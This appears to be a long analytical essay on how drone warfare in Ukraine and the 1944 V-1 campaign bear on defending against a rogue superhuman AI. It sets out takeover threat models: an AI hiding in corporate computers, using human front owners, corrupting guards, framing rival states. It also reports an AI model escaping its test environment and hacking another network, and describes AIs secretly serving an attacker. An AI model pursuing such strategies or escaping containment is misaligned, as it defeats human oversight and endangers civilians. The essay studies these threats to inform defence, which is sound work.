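Kherson, just across the Dnipro River from Russian units, is the best-documented case of small drones attacking a city's residents over a long period. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, draws on interviews with 91 people and on 124 videos that the commission matched to locations. It concludes that Russian drone crews deliberately attacked civilians and that these attacks amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity. Russia did not cooperate, so the commission could not check Russian allegations of similar Ukrainian attacks.

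The defences seem to have improved quickly. In one week of September 2025, Ukrainian forces counted 2,276 FPV attacks on the Kherson region and stopped 81% of them, according to Odessa Journal (2025). In a week of April 2026, they counted 5,490 and stopped 96%, according to Odessa Journal (2026). Attacks more than doubled, but the number that got through fell from 426 to 235.

These are the defenders' own counts. Ukrinform's *Three-tier system to defend against Russian drones built in Kherson region* reports that the regional governor, Oleksandr Prokudin, said 97,000 drones attacked the region in 2025 and the defences destroyed 93,000 of them. That is 96% for the whole year, which is hard to reconcile with 81% in September.

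Casualties are a rougher but more reliable measure. In 30 days of summer 2024, about 3,300 drone attacks killed seven people and injured 112, or one casualty for every 28 attacks. By Prokudin's figures, drones killed 130 people and injured 1,195 in 2025, or one casualty for every 73 attacks. Jamming and nets probably explain part of the drop in casualties per attack, but many residents had also left or stopped going out.

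Kherson remained dangerous despite a high interception rate. In July 2026, attacks with all kinds of weapons killed 34 people there and wounded 424, according to UN figures in Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*. Air-raid alerts are little help against short-range drones, because people can't learn from a nationwide alert whether the road to the shop is safe.

People and services adapted in several ways:

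- Workers had hung nets over more than 100 kilometres of roads and important sites, and Prokudin said crews removed drones from them every day. The military has identified sites for 217 kilometres of net tunnels, according to MOST (2026).
- Mobile gun crews went after fibre-optic drones, which jamming cannot stop, according to 112.ua's *Drone attacks on Kherson region have increased tenfold*.
- Residents stayed indoors, went out on cloudy days and kept under trees.
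- Villagers hid their generators, drove the wounded out themselves and charged their phones at shared points.

None of this kept normal life going near the river. By October 2025 the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine had documented attacks along more than 300 kilometres of it. Most shops, pharmacies, transport and medical facilities in the affected places had closed. One repaired ambulance lasted 12 days before a drone hit it again. Thousands of people had left, and some areas were almost empty. The drones had made whole communities unlivable while killing a small share of their residents. Local authorities put the dead at just over 200 since July 2024.

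Evacuation did protect people. Children made up less than 2% of the civilians killed or injured by short-range drones up to April 2025, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Deadly Drones* (2025). The report partly attributes this to the compulsory evacuation of families. People over 60, who are often less able or willing to leave, made up 34% of casualties but only 25% of the population.

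### Whether small drones could hunt people in great numbers

Kherson's residents describe the drone attacks as hunting, and Prokudin's figures allow a crude estimate of what it would take to hunt a whole country's population. If 4,000 drones got through in 2025 and killed 130 people, one person died for every 31 drones that got through. If the defences stopped only 81% of the drones, the rate was about one death for every 140. At the deadlier rate, killing half of a population of 40 million would require about 620 million drones to get through, which is 62 years of the output Zelensky claims for Ukraine. If superhuman control made each drone two to six times as effective, the number needed would fall to between 100 and 310 million.

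The estimate could easily be too high. Many of the drones in Kherson were aimed at vehicles, buildings or soldiers, and residents knew the danger. A surprise attack on people in the open would kill far more per drone at first. If every drone killed one person, 20 million would be enough, which is two years of Ukraine's claimed output. Production limits alone therefore do not rule out killing on this scale. Most of the difference between 20 million and 620 million comes from interception, shelter and people's own caution, and defenders can strengthen all three.

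Range and recharging also limit the attacker. According to the UN monitors, short-range drones have a range of about 30 kilometres and a battery life of about an hour. At 100 kilometres an hour, flying 30 kilometres out and back takes 36 minutes and leaves 24 for searching. If recharging takes another hour, each drone can search for only a fifth of the time, so watching one area continuously takes five drones. One-way drones avoid the return trip, but the attacker has to replace each one. Reaching every part of a 600,000-square-kilometre country would take more than 200 launch sites, nearly all inside the country, where the defenders can look for them.

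Bad weather protects people less than it did early in the campaign, when cloud gave them some cover. By late 2025, witnesses were reporting drones in bad weather and at night.

Buildings help more, though some protect people better than others. The drones in Kherson mostly struck people outdoors or in vehicles. To find someone inside a large building, a drone has to get through doors and search rooms, often with a poor signal, and its small charge will rarely bring down a concrete structure. But the commission also found that drones had flown in through windows and burned down houses. A basement or a concrete building shelters people much better than a cottage. Homes that look empty are also safer, and one woman had stopped hanging her washing outside because it showed that people lived there.

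Killing a large part of a population would also take time. If 60,000 people remain in Kherson, killing half of them at July's rate of 34 deaths a month would take more than 70 years, and an attack ten times as deadly would still take seven. Russia makes millions of FPV drones a year, but short-range drones caused only 19% of Ukraine's civilian casualties in October 2026, killing 68 people, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). Missiles and long-range drones together caused 55%.

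So hunting people one by one looks like a poor way to destroy a population that has warning and somewhere to hide. But people in hiding still need water, food and heat. If these supplies failed for months, hunger, cold and disease could kill many more people than the drones did, so an attack on services could end up achieving the third aim.

### Keeping the power on

Russia has been trying for years to cut off Ukraine's power and heating with missiles and drones. Several attacks in 2025 each used more than 500 missiles and drones combined, according to the United Nations in Ukraine (2025). Humanity & Inclusion's *Report on the use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (2026) cites a count of 14 large combined attacks in the winter of 2026, with long blackouts and heating failures. The attacks intensified again in October 2026 and also cut off water in some cities. The UN Human Rights Monitoring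 Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026) noted that the country was about to enter its fifth winter of full-scale war.

The authorities responded with rolling outages, which spread the shortage across districts on a schedule. If a grid can supply only three-quarters of what people want to use, its operators can cut off each district in turn for six hours a day. Without such cuts, the overload could bring down the whole network. Households can plan around a schedule, and hospitals and water pumps can usually stay connected. Ukraine has so far limited the attack's effect on its services, at a heavy cost and with much foreign help.

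Whether a country can keep this up depends on how quickly it repairs the damage. In a long campaign,

sites out of action = sites disabled per month × months to repair each one

Suppose a grid has 200 large substations, attacks disable ten a month, and each takes three months to repair. About 30, or 15%, are then out of action at any time. If an AI doubled the rate of damage, 60 would be out, and rationing might no longer keep the grid running. If the defenders had spare transformers ready and cut repairs to one month, only 20 would be out even at the doubled rate. In this example, a stock of spares reduces outages as much as shooting down two-thirds of the drones that would have hit.

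The formula also explains why villages along the Dnipro lost services permanently while the national grid kept working. One man told the commission that drones arrived within 15 to 20 minutes if they spotted repair work. If crews cannot reach damaged sites, the number out of action keeps rising until every site is lost. Today the danger to repair crews is mostly confined to places within about 30 kilometres of the front. An AI with launchers deep inside a country could spread it much further, and the defenders would then have to protect repair crews as they now protect power stations.

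## Attacking factories, launch sites and control systems

Defenders would have less to protect and repair if they destroyed drones before launch. Drones in a depot stand close together and can't swerve, so one bomb may destroy dozens of them. The gain is largest when an attack is close to the size that saturates the defences. An attack by 60 drones would sink all five ships in the earlier example, but destroying ten of those drones on the ground would save all five.

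A strike on a factory prevents roughly

*c* × *P* × *T* drones

where *c* is the chance that the strike finds, reaches and disables the right target, *P* is the factory's monthly output, and *T* is the number of months the enemy needs to restore it. If a factory makes 5,000 drones a month, the strike has an even chance of success and repairs take two months, the strike prevents 5,000 drones on average. Stopping those in the air with two $15,000 interceptors each would cost $150 million. If the enemy can restore output in a week, the strike prevents only about 600.

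Stockpiles delay the effect of attacking factories. If Russia has 10,000 attack drones in reserve, it could keep up November's launch rate for about seven weeks after losing every factory.

### The bombing of the V-1 sites

Before the first V-1 flew, Allied bombers dropped almost 32,000 tons of bombs on suspected V-weapon sites in northern France. The tonnages below come from *Summary of Anglo-American Air Effort against Suspected Flying-Bomb and Rocket Installations*, an appendix to the British official history.

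| Type of site | Tons of bombs, December 1943 – 12 June 1944 | Role in the summer V-1 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 96 "ski sites" (permanent launch sites) | 23,196 | None |
| Seven large bunkers | 8,130 | None known |
| "Supply sites" | 293 | None; the Germans stored V-1s elsewhere |
| "Modified" sites (simple, camouflaged launch ramps) | One failed trial attack | Launched the V-1s |

The bombing forced the Germans to abandon the ski sites, and attacks on railways delayed supplies to the replacement sites. The Germans planned to launch about 500 V-1s on the night of 12 June but launched only ten, mainly because safety equipment had not arrived. Three days later they launched nearly 300 in about a day.

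The Allies then bombed much harder, with little effect. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American official history, bombers dropped 40,418 tons in the month or so up to 14 July, and the defences plotted 2,934 V-1s. Over about the next month, bombers dropped 29% less, 28,662 tons, but the number of V-1s plotted still fell slightly, to 2,667.

One reason is that the Germans had more launch sites than they needed. On the night of 15 June, 55 sites launched 244 V-1s at London in 14 hours, or about 4.4 each. At that rate, 23 sites could have launched the usual 100 a day. The Allies had identified 88 modified sites in the main launch area by mid-July, so to reduce the launch rate they would have had to keep about three-quarters of them out of action at once. They had attacked 68, but *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of the British history, finds that enough sites always survived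 to launch every V-1 delivered. The Germans also built new sites faster than the bombers destroyed existing ones.

The two underground depots that supplied the launch sites, at Nucourt and Saint-Leu-d'Esserent, were better targets. Heavy raids on them in late June and early July caused a sharp but temporary drop in launches. The Allies had already lost about two weeks because they wrongly thought the V-1s were stored at other locations, known as supply sites.

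Factories in Germany were harder to reach. The RAF lost 5% of the bombers it sent against a V-weapon plant at Rüsselsheim, compared with under 1% in its other attacks on V-weapon targets that summer. Raids on another factory helped persuade the Germans to move V-1 assembly to a safer place.

In July and August, the campaign took a fifth of the heavy bombers' sorties and more than a quarter of their bombs. General Carl Spaatz, the American bomber commander, had told Eisenhower on 29 June that attacks on launch sites could not achieve enough to justify the effort, but Eisenhower kept them as a top priority. Launches from France stopped on 1 September, mainly because Allied armies were overrunning the area.

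### Yelabuga, the Russian airfields and Iran

Russia's largest drone factory is in the Alabuga industrial zone near Yelabuga, about 1,200 kilometres from Ukraine, according to Militarnyi's *Strike Drones Hit Shahed Kamikaze Drone Plant in Yelabuga*. Ukraine claimed a strike on the city in April 2024, and more attacks followed in April, May and June 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones just hit Russian factory making Shahed UAVs* (2025).

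The Russian drone factory's output rose despite Ukraine's strikes. The original plan was for 6,000 drones a year, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine destroys key Russian drone factory*, but later estimates put production at over 5,000 a month. Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* notes that the factory also added a production wing while it was under attack. FlightGlobal reported that a study of satellite images counted 116 buildings at the site, up from two in 2021. The Kyiv Independent reported that Russia launched over 54,000 Gerans and decoys in 2025 and was launching them at a faster rate in early 2026.

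This is good evidence that occasional raids don't stop a growing factory, but weak evidence about a sustained campaign. The Kyiv Independent complains that Russia's drone plants worked for months without steady attacks, and bne IntelliNews even called Yelabuga "untouched" in 2026, contradicting reports of earlier strikes. Nobody knows how many drones the plant would have made without the attacks. Russia also has a second assembly line at Izhevsk, so losing Yelabuga would not end production.

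The strikes also helped Ukraine by forcing Russia to defend the plant with weapons that then couldn't protect oil refineries or airfields elsewhere. Russia built a tower there for a Pantsir air-defence system, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds air defense towers around drone factory*. By October 2026 the zone had 33 air-defence positions around it, the Ukrainian outlet DSnews (2026) reported.

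A supplier with no substitute may be a better target than an assembly plant. Zoria (2026), in *One Russian plant makes explosives no other factory in the country does*, reports at least three attacks that year on the plant, which is in Dzerzhinsk and also fills aircraft bombs. The latest attack, on 4 December, was too recent to show any effect on supply.

Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, Operation Spiderweb, met the conditions for a successful strike much better. Ukrainian agents hid 117 small drones in lorries and launched them close to the bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and ten destroyed. The bombers stood in the open, and Russia can't easily replace them because it no longer builds most of those types. But bombers launch cruise missiles, not Shaheds, and the raid stopped neither kind of attack.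 Later that week Russia sent more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles against Ukraine in one night.

The fastest fall in launches came in 2026, when Iran's drone attacks dropped 83% within a week while American and Israeli forces were striking its launchers and stocks from the air. If Iran began by launching about 500 drones a day, its average for the first four days, it was still launching around 85 a day after the drop. Some of the fall may have come from Iran saving drones for later or having used the ones that were ready, so 83% is probably an upper limit on what the strikes achieved. American and Israeli aircraft could also fly over Iran day after day, which the defenders in a war with an AI might not be able to do over enemy territory.

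### What an AI would need to protect

A superhuman AI can't copy a factory the way it can copy itself. The table gives a rough judgement of how the AI's main physical needs compare as targets.

| Target | How easy to find | Time to replace | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Easy if large, from their power use and heat | Years for the building | The AI may have copies elsewhere |
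| Power supply | Easy | Days for a line; a year or more for a large transformer | Backup generators; civilians share the grid |
| Chip plants | Easy | Years | Chips already in use keep working |
| Communications | Partly | Hours to months | Many alternative routes, which defenders need too |
| Drone factories | Easy if large | Weeks to months | Production may move to small workshops |
| Launch sites | Hard before the first launch | Hours to days | Cheap and easy to move |

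Launch sites look like the worst targets, much as they were in 1944. Chip plants take longest to replace, but destroying them would do little in a six-month war. The best targets are probably explosives plants, engine and motor suppliers, and large depots, because losing them would reduce drone launches within weeks or months.

Karnofsky argues that the AI would prepare for such attacks by first securing one or more headquarters where people could not shut it down. Human allies could own the property on paper, so the authorities might see only an ordinary business. The AI could go underground, spread over many sites or hide inside the computers of companies that thought it was working for them. It could also acquire enough weapons to make governments hesitate to attack, as some small countries have.

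How well attacks on the AI's computers work depends on how much hardware it has to hide. A 700-watt H100 chip running at full speed can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough to run ten copies of the human-level AI in Karnofsky's estimate.

| Copies | Chips | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts, as much as a few hundred homes |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 70 megawatts, as much as a small city |
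| 300 million | 30 million | 21,000 megawatts, as much as about 20 large nuclear reactors |

Chips rarely run at full speed and cooling uses additional power, though newer chips do more with each watt. A hidden base could therefore house the equivalent of a large general staff, but not the hundreds of millions of workers in Karnofsky's argument. Large drone factories would also be difficult to hide. This makes Karnofsky's reply stronger for the AI's command than for its industry, unless the factories belong to a company or government that looks legitimate.

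Reaching the targets can be the harder problem. A government can cut the power to a data centre on its own soil, but it may have no good way to disable one in another great power's territory. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The essay is criticising the idea that rival states could deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to disable the infrastructure it needs. Defenders would face the same limit if an AI took over in a nuclear-armed state.

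### Three last resorts

Strikes on particular buildings won't remove an AI that has already spread around the world. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures the United States might take quickly and alone in that situation.

Nuclear warheads exploding high above the Earth would create a **high-altitude electromagnetic pulse**, which induces damaging voltages in electronics. Each explosion could produce a field of more than 75% of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would also need time to recover between explosions.

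Even then, the damage is uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse's field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulse could wreck the power grid that people depend on while shielded robots kept working. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

**A global internet shutdown.** The operators of the main networks could stop announcing the routes that data should follow, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States. Shutting down the servers at the top of the internet's address book looks more feasible, since American organisations run nine of the 12 groups. Most look-ups would fail after about a day, but an AI that had stored the numerical addresses wouldn't need look-ups. Cutting the physical links would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and 600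 undersea cables (including planned cables). Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread but would not remove the AI. It would also disrupt finance, public safety and military work, and people would have to hunt down the remaining copies without internet access.

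**Specialised counter-AI.** One kind of program, "digital vermin", would multiply and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. This second program might have whole data centres at its disposal, while the rogue AI had to steal computing power. But restrictions tight enough to keep it under human control may leave it too weak to win, and without them it may become a second rogue AI. No such tools exist yet, although Vermeer considers them more likely to work than the other two measures.

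The paper concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on plans agreed with other countries beforehand. Vox quotes Vermeer as saying people present "wild options" as if they were viable.

This is a strong argument against counting on a last-minute rescue. It applies less to weakening a drone attack, because the paper excludes local measures such as cutting power to data centres, and sets aside strikes on infrastructure as hard to carry out worldwide. Defenders don't have to delete every copy of the AI to stop its drones, because destroying its factories and depots would leave the surviving copies with far fewer drones to command.

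### When nobody knows who is attacking

Any strike also requires deciding whom to strike. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which tested how American officials and analysts might make that decision. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 participants each time playing the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

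In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption nationwide. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives were unknown.

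In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

- If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

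The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was behind the attack, such as isolating suspect data centres, defending critical infrastructure better and planning how to disable dangerous robots and drones. They realised they didn't know which systems were most at risk, or how to shut down some without shutting down all.

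Four short runs can't show how a real government would act, and the scenario told the players who was responsible after a week. A superhuman AI would presumably try to keep governments uncertain for longer, perhaps by planting evidence against a rival state. In a week of delay, the hidden drone force in the earlier example could launch about 10,000 drones. Worse, a mistaken strike could start a war between the countries that most needed to cooperate.

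### Whether society can be hardened

If striking back is so difficult, it may be better to stop the AI from seizing weapons and infrastructure. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that this may be possible even against a superintelligence. They propose building safeguards on the limits of physics, computation and information theory, which a superintelligence would still face.

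Vermeer and Heitzenrater give the example of a secret message that an AI tries to intercept. The defenders add protection as they assume a more capable AI. They take the keys offline, shield the equipment against radio signals and finally use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. No amount of intelligence can recover the message from the coded text alone. The AI could still try to persuade someone to hand over the key, so the defenders can require several people to act together. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to slow the AI down, make it work harder and make it easier to catch, but they don't claim that the protection would be perfect.

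If a drone depot needs the consent of three guards, and an AI has a 10% chance of corrupting any one of them, its chance of corrupting all three is 0.1%. With 1,000 attempts at different depots, it would probably succeed at least once. But if each failed attempt had a 5% chance of exposing the AI, it could expect discovery after about 20 attempts, when its chance of having succeeded would be only 2%. This calculation assumes that the guards decide independently, so it would not hold if one forged order could convince all three.

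Critics reply that people have already beaten many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection. Critics also question whether governments could protect so many weapons, power plants, water systems and connected cars before a fast-improving AI was ready to attack, or would even try while many leaders still doubt the danger. An AI that discovered new science could also attack in ways nobody had prepared for.

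The critics seem right that society as a whole has too many weak points to secure quickly. The case for hardening is stronger for a few systems, such as the controls that launch armed drones and the switches that cut power to large data centres. Governments know where these are and could require several people to operate them by hand. That would make it harder for an AI to start a war with the defenders' own weapons, but it would not stop drones the AI had built for itself.

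## Giving the defenders their own AI

Defenders could use strong AI of their own against a superhuman AI. If both sides then planned, aimed and assigned targets about equally well, the side with more drones, interceptors and factories should win.

The defenders' AI could help enough even if it is not quite as good as the attacker's. Suppose superhuman control makes each of the attacker's drones worth four under human control (within the range estimated earlier), and equally well-controlled drones trade one for one. Defenders relying on human control would need four times as many drones to match the attacker. If their AI made each of their drones worth three, they would need only a third more (4 ÷ 3). Existing militaries start with a large material lead, so closing most of the gap in skill might be enough.

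The head of Ukraine's defence AI effort predicts that the advantage will go to whichever system has more data and analyses it better, rather than to the side with more material (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*). That might help defenders who had been fighting drones for years, unless the attacker stole their data.

### What AI does in air defence in 2026

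At the end of last winter, interceptor drones accounted for about 30% of the Russian drones that Ukraine destroyed (Romanenko, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*, 2026). AI helps mainly in the last few moments, when software locks on to the target and steers. According to a New York Times report that Low (2026) reposted in June, there have been "dozens" of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November. That is a tiny share of the interceptors' kills. If Russia launched 5,000 such drones a month, Ukraine stopped 80% of them, and interceptors made 30% of the kills, then interceptors destroyed over 8,000 in seven months. Even 100 AI-assisted strikes would be little more than 1% of that.

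Ukraine has also used a more automatic interceptor in combat. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that software handled 95% of the process when the interceptor shot down a Shahed. The interceptor flies to, identifies, tracks and attacks its target by itself, according to a defence ministry account carried by Unmanned Airspace. Its maker took it from prototype to combat in less than a year. The 95% figure measures how much of the process is automatic, and the hit rate could be much lower.

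For several other systems, the evidence comes mostly from the companies selling them:

- The American company Powerus says its Guardian 3 interceptor takes off when a radar detects a threat, then finds and strikes it without a pilot. Its president told Terrill (2026), in *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors*, that pilots still control most Ukrainian interceptors by hand. That suits Ukraine, which has whole brigades of drone pilots, but few other countries do.
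- The Pentagon is testing Edda, an AI-driven turret. The suppliers claim it can engage drones for as little as $7 each, but one supplier's chief executive could not disclose details of the tests, according to Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms*.
- Denmark has ordered an AI-based command system for countering drones, according to Militarnyi's *Denmark Orders AI-Based Command and Control System to Counter Drones* (2026). An order is not yet evidence of performance.

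AI in combat therefore mostly steers single interceptors and aims single guns. There seems to be little public evidence that it already detects large attacks and divides the targets among many weapons. Russia also uses some AI to plan strikes on Ukrainian cities and recognise targets, a Ukrainian air force deputy commander told Ukrinform in October.

### Sharing out targets when sensors miss things

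Evidence on assigning interceptors comes mainly from simulations. In Allen's study for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the interceptors detected every intruder. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) tested cases where interceptors don't detect every intruder.

Six interceptors guarded a site against ten attackers and could fly at least 3.5 times as fast as them. A central computer ranked the detected attackers at short intervals, using a combination of how soon each would arrive, how close it was, how central it seemed to the swarm's communications and how likely it was to break through. It then chose the best overall set of pairings between interceptors and attackers.

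With perfect sensing, the defence stopped 99.9% of attackers over 5,000 runs. When detection became less reliable with distance and noise, it stopped 85.6%. At that rate, about 1.4 attackers in an attack of ten would get through on average. If each interception were independent, the defence would stop all ten only 21% of the time (0.856¹⁰).

Pandey and Muniraj also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, with 100 runs for each version and imperfect sensing throughout.

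| Version | Runs in which nothing got through |
|---|---|
| Full method | 23% |
| No forecast of which attackers will break through | 23% |
| Ranking by time alone | 26% |
| A simple rule that takes the best-looking pairing each time | 7% |

The differences between the top three could easily be due to chance. Dropping the forecast also cut the computing time per run from 2.6 seconds to 0.4 on a laptop processor. As in Allen's study, good assignment matters a great deal, but ordinary methods provide most of the benefit. A defender with money for only one improvement should probably buy better sensors rather than a better planner.

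The simulated attackers took the fastest route or followed fixed patterns, and did not try to dodge the interceptors. The simulation also assumed secure, reliable links between the central computer and the interceptors, which a superhuman attacker would try to break.

### If the defenders' AI is weaker

Nobody has measured the gap between a defender's AI and a hostile superhuman one. The closest public measure is the gap between the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. A country without access to the closed models would have to use the open-weight ones.

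Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a public closed model first matched each open model's benchmark score. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when it came out a month earlier.

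The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the research group Epoch AI's estimate from October, though Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

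A gap of a few months matters little for air defence today, because the software that aims an interceptor is much simpler than any of these models, and engineers can write it with help from either kind. Armed forces are also far slower to adopt AI than rivals are to copy it. Scharre estimates that the US military is five to ten years behind the frontier, at least eight times the gap in cybersecurity.

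Being a few months behind can already matter on a task that AI has only just mastered. Mantell and Stewart report that in half a year the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, so a player whose AI was six months behind would still have been struggling to win.

How much a given lag matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. One common measure of ability is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. If that length doubles every *D* months, a follower *L* months behind faces a leader that can handle tasks

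2^(*L* ÷ *D*)

times as long. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag by 4.4 months and that closed models double every 5.5, which gives a ratio of 1.74. The table shows what happens to that ratio if progress speeds up.

| Leader's doubling time | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 1 year behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months (Mozilla's estimate) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
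| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | about 4,100 |

Followers have recently been catching up, since Mozilla finds that open models double every 3.9 months. That could reverse if a leading AI sped up its own development and nobody else could learn from it. Raschka points out that companies may reach a score privately before they release anything, so an unreleased hostile AI could have a larger lead than the public gap.

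These ratios apply to software tasks, and an attacker that can handle tasks 64 times as long will not get 64 times as much out of each drone. In the earlier worked example, control multiplied the attacker's results by only about 11, even if every drone hit. A large lead would probably matter more in designing weapons and deceiving people, where nobody knows the upper limit.

### If the defenders cannot trust it

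The closest match for a rogue AI might be another copy of the same model, which its developer could still run. But the defenders would also have the most reason to distrust that model. People who expect AI to defeat humanity argue that a balance of power between AIs does not protect people if the AIs on both sides would rather cooperate.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's report on AI hacking, describes how, by July, an AI model had escaped its test environment and broken into another organisation's working network. This shows that developers cannot always contain their models. It is much weaker evidence that a defender's AI would change sides, because a model can break rules to finish a task without sharing another AI's aims.

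Defenders could use AIs from different developers to check one another. Suppose each of two AIs has an independent 10% chance of secretly serving the attacker. If both have to agree before a weapon fires, there is a 1% chance that they could order a treacherous shot together, but a 19% chance that at least one could block the defence. If either can fire alone, the chance of a treacherous shot rises to 19% and the chance of a blocked defence falls to 1%. The better rule depends on the weapon. Letting either AI fire makes sense for short-range guns around a power station with no friendly aircraft nearby, but not for long-range missiles. If the two AIs were trained on similar data with similar methods, they might fail together, and the second would add little protection.

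The defenders can also limit what their AI is able to do. In its analysis of specialised counter-AI, RAND warned that an AI under tight enough restrictions may be too weak to win. The restrictions are much less of a handicap if the AI only has to track a target across the sky and steer towards it. Software that can do nothing else cannot plan a betrayal. It could still contain a hidden flaw if an untrustworthy AI had helped to write it, and ordinary tests might miss a flaw that only a rare signal would trigger.

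### If people have to approve every shot

Ukraine's defence AI centre, which opened in March, keeps a "human in the loop", according to LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026) ("The question is not how to reach 100% autonomy"). Ukrainian developers and soldiers also want a person to make the final decision to use force, according to The Public's *Ukraine is testing AI-powered interceptor drones to combat 'Shaheds'*. Human approval protects friendly aircraft and civilians, but it takes time. Katola reports that a gun crew may have six seconds against the faster drones, so an approval that took five seconds would use up most of that time.

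Much of the delay is avoidable. The laser in the earlier example, which destroyed 13 Shaheds before the next one arrived, would destroy only eight if it waited five seconds for approval before every shot. If the operator approves the next target while the laser is still burning the current one, only the first approval delays it, and it destroys 13 again.

More people can also share the work. If 300 drones arrive in five minutes, the defenders have to approve 60 shots a minute. One person taking five seconds over each can approve 12 a minute, so five people could keep up. But someone who has to decide every five seconds will probably accept whatever the software proposes, so their approval adds little human judgement.

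Commanders could instead authorize a weapon in advance to fire, for the next hour, at anything in a certain area that does not send a friendly signal. This removes the delay, but the attacker could imitate the signal or trick the defenders into shooting down their own aircraft.

### If the attacker gets into the network

AI that coordinates many weapons needs a network, which attackers could break into and, at worst, use to aim the defenders' weapons. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that an open-weight model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Air-defence networks differ from web browsers, but a superhuman AI would be much better at this kind of work than today's open models.

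A turret with its own radar and computer needs no outside connection, and an interceptor that finds its own target needs none after launch. But defenders who disconnect their weapons lose some coordination. Like the drones in the earlier example, 100 disconnected guns choosing targets at random would fire at only about 63 of 100 targets. The defenders can recover much of that loss by assigning each gun its own section of sky in advance. An attacker that learned the sections would send its drones through one of them, and the other guns would get no signal to help.

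### Whether the defence has to be as clever as the attack

These objections are weaker if good air defence needs only modest intelligence, and the arithmetic of aiming partly supports this. A weapon that hits with half its shots uses an average of two per kill. At an 80% hit rate it uses 1.25, and at 95% it uses 1.05. No amount of intelligence could reduce that below one. Improving from 50% to 80% therefore saves over a third of the ammunition, while improving from 95% to 100% saves only about 5%.

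How much a higher hit rate reduces the number of drones that get through depends on how many shots the defenders have time to take. Suppose 1,000 drones attack and there is time for one shot at each. Raising the hit rate from 95% to 99% cuts the number that get through from 50 to ten, which matters a great deal if each can destroy a transformer. If there is time for a second shot at every survivor, the same improvement cuts the number from two or three to practically none. Extra skill therefore helps more when the defenders are short of time than when they are short of ammunition.

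Ukraine has not reached this stage against jet-powered Shaheds. A third of them evaded interception in October, according to *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026). Some escaped because interceptors were too slow or too few, which better software alone would not fix.

Narrow systems are most likely to fail when the attacker does something new. According to Air Force Times, Russia has fitted drones with infrared spotlights that blind interceptor pilots and armed some with air-to-air missiles. Euromaidan Press reports that some Shaheds now carry jammers. A jammer would not stop an interceptor whose software steers without a radio link, but a spotlight could still blind its camera, and every interceptor with the same software might fail on the same night.

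People or a general AI would then have to find the problem and retrain the software. They can do this away from the front and test the new version before installing it on any weapon, so the defenders can benefit from a general AI without putting it in command of their weapons. However, the defenders have to survive until the new version is ready.

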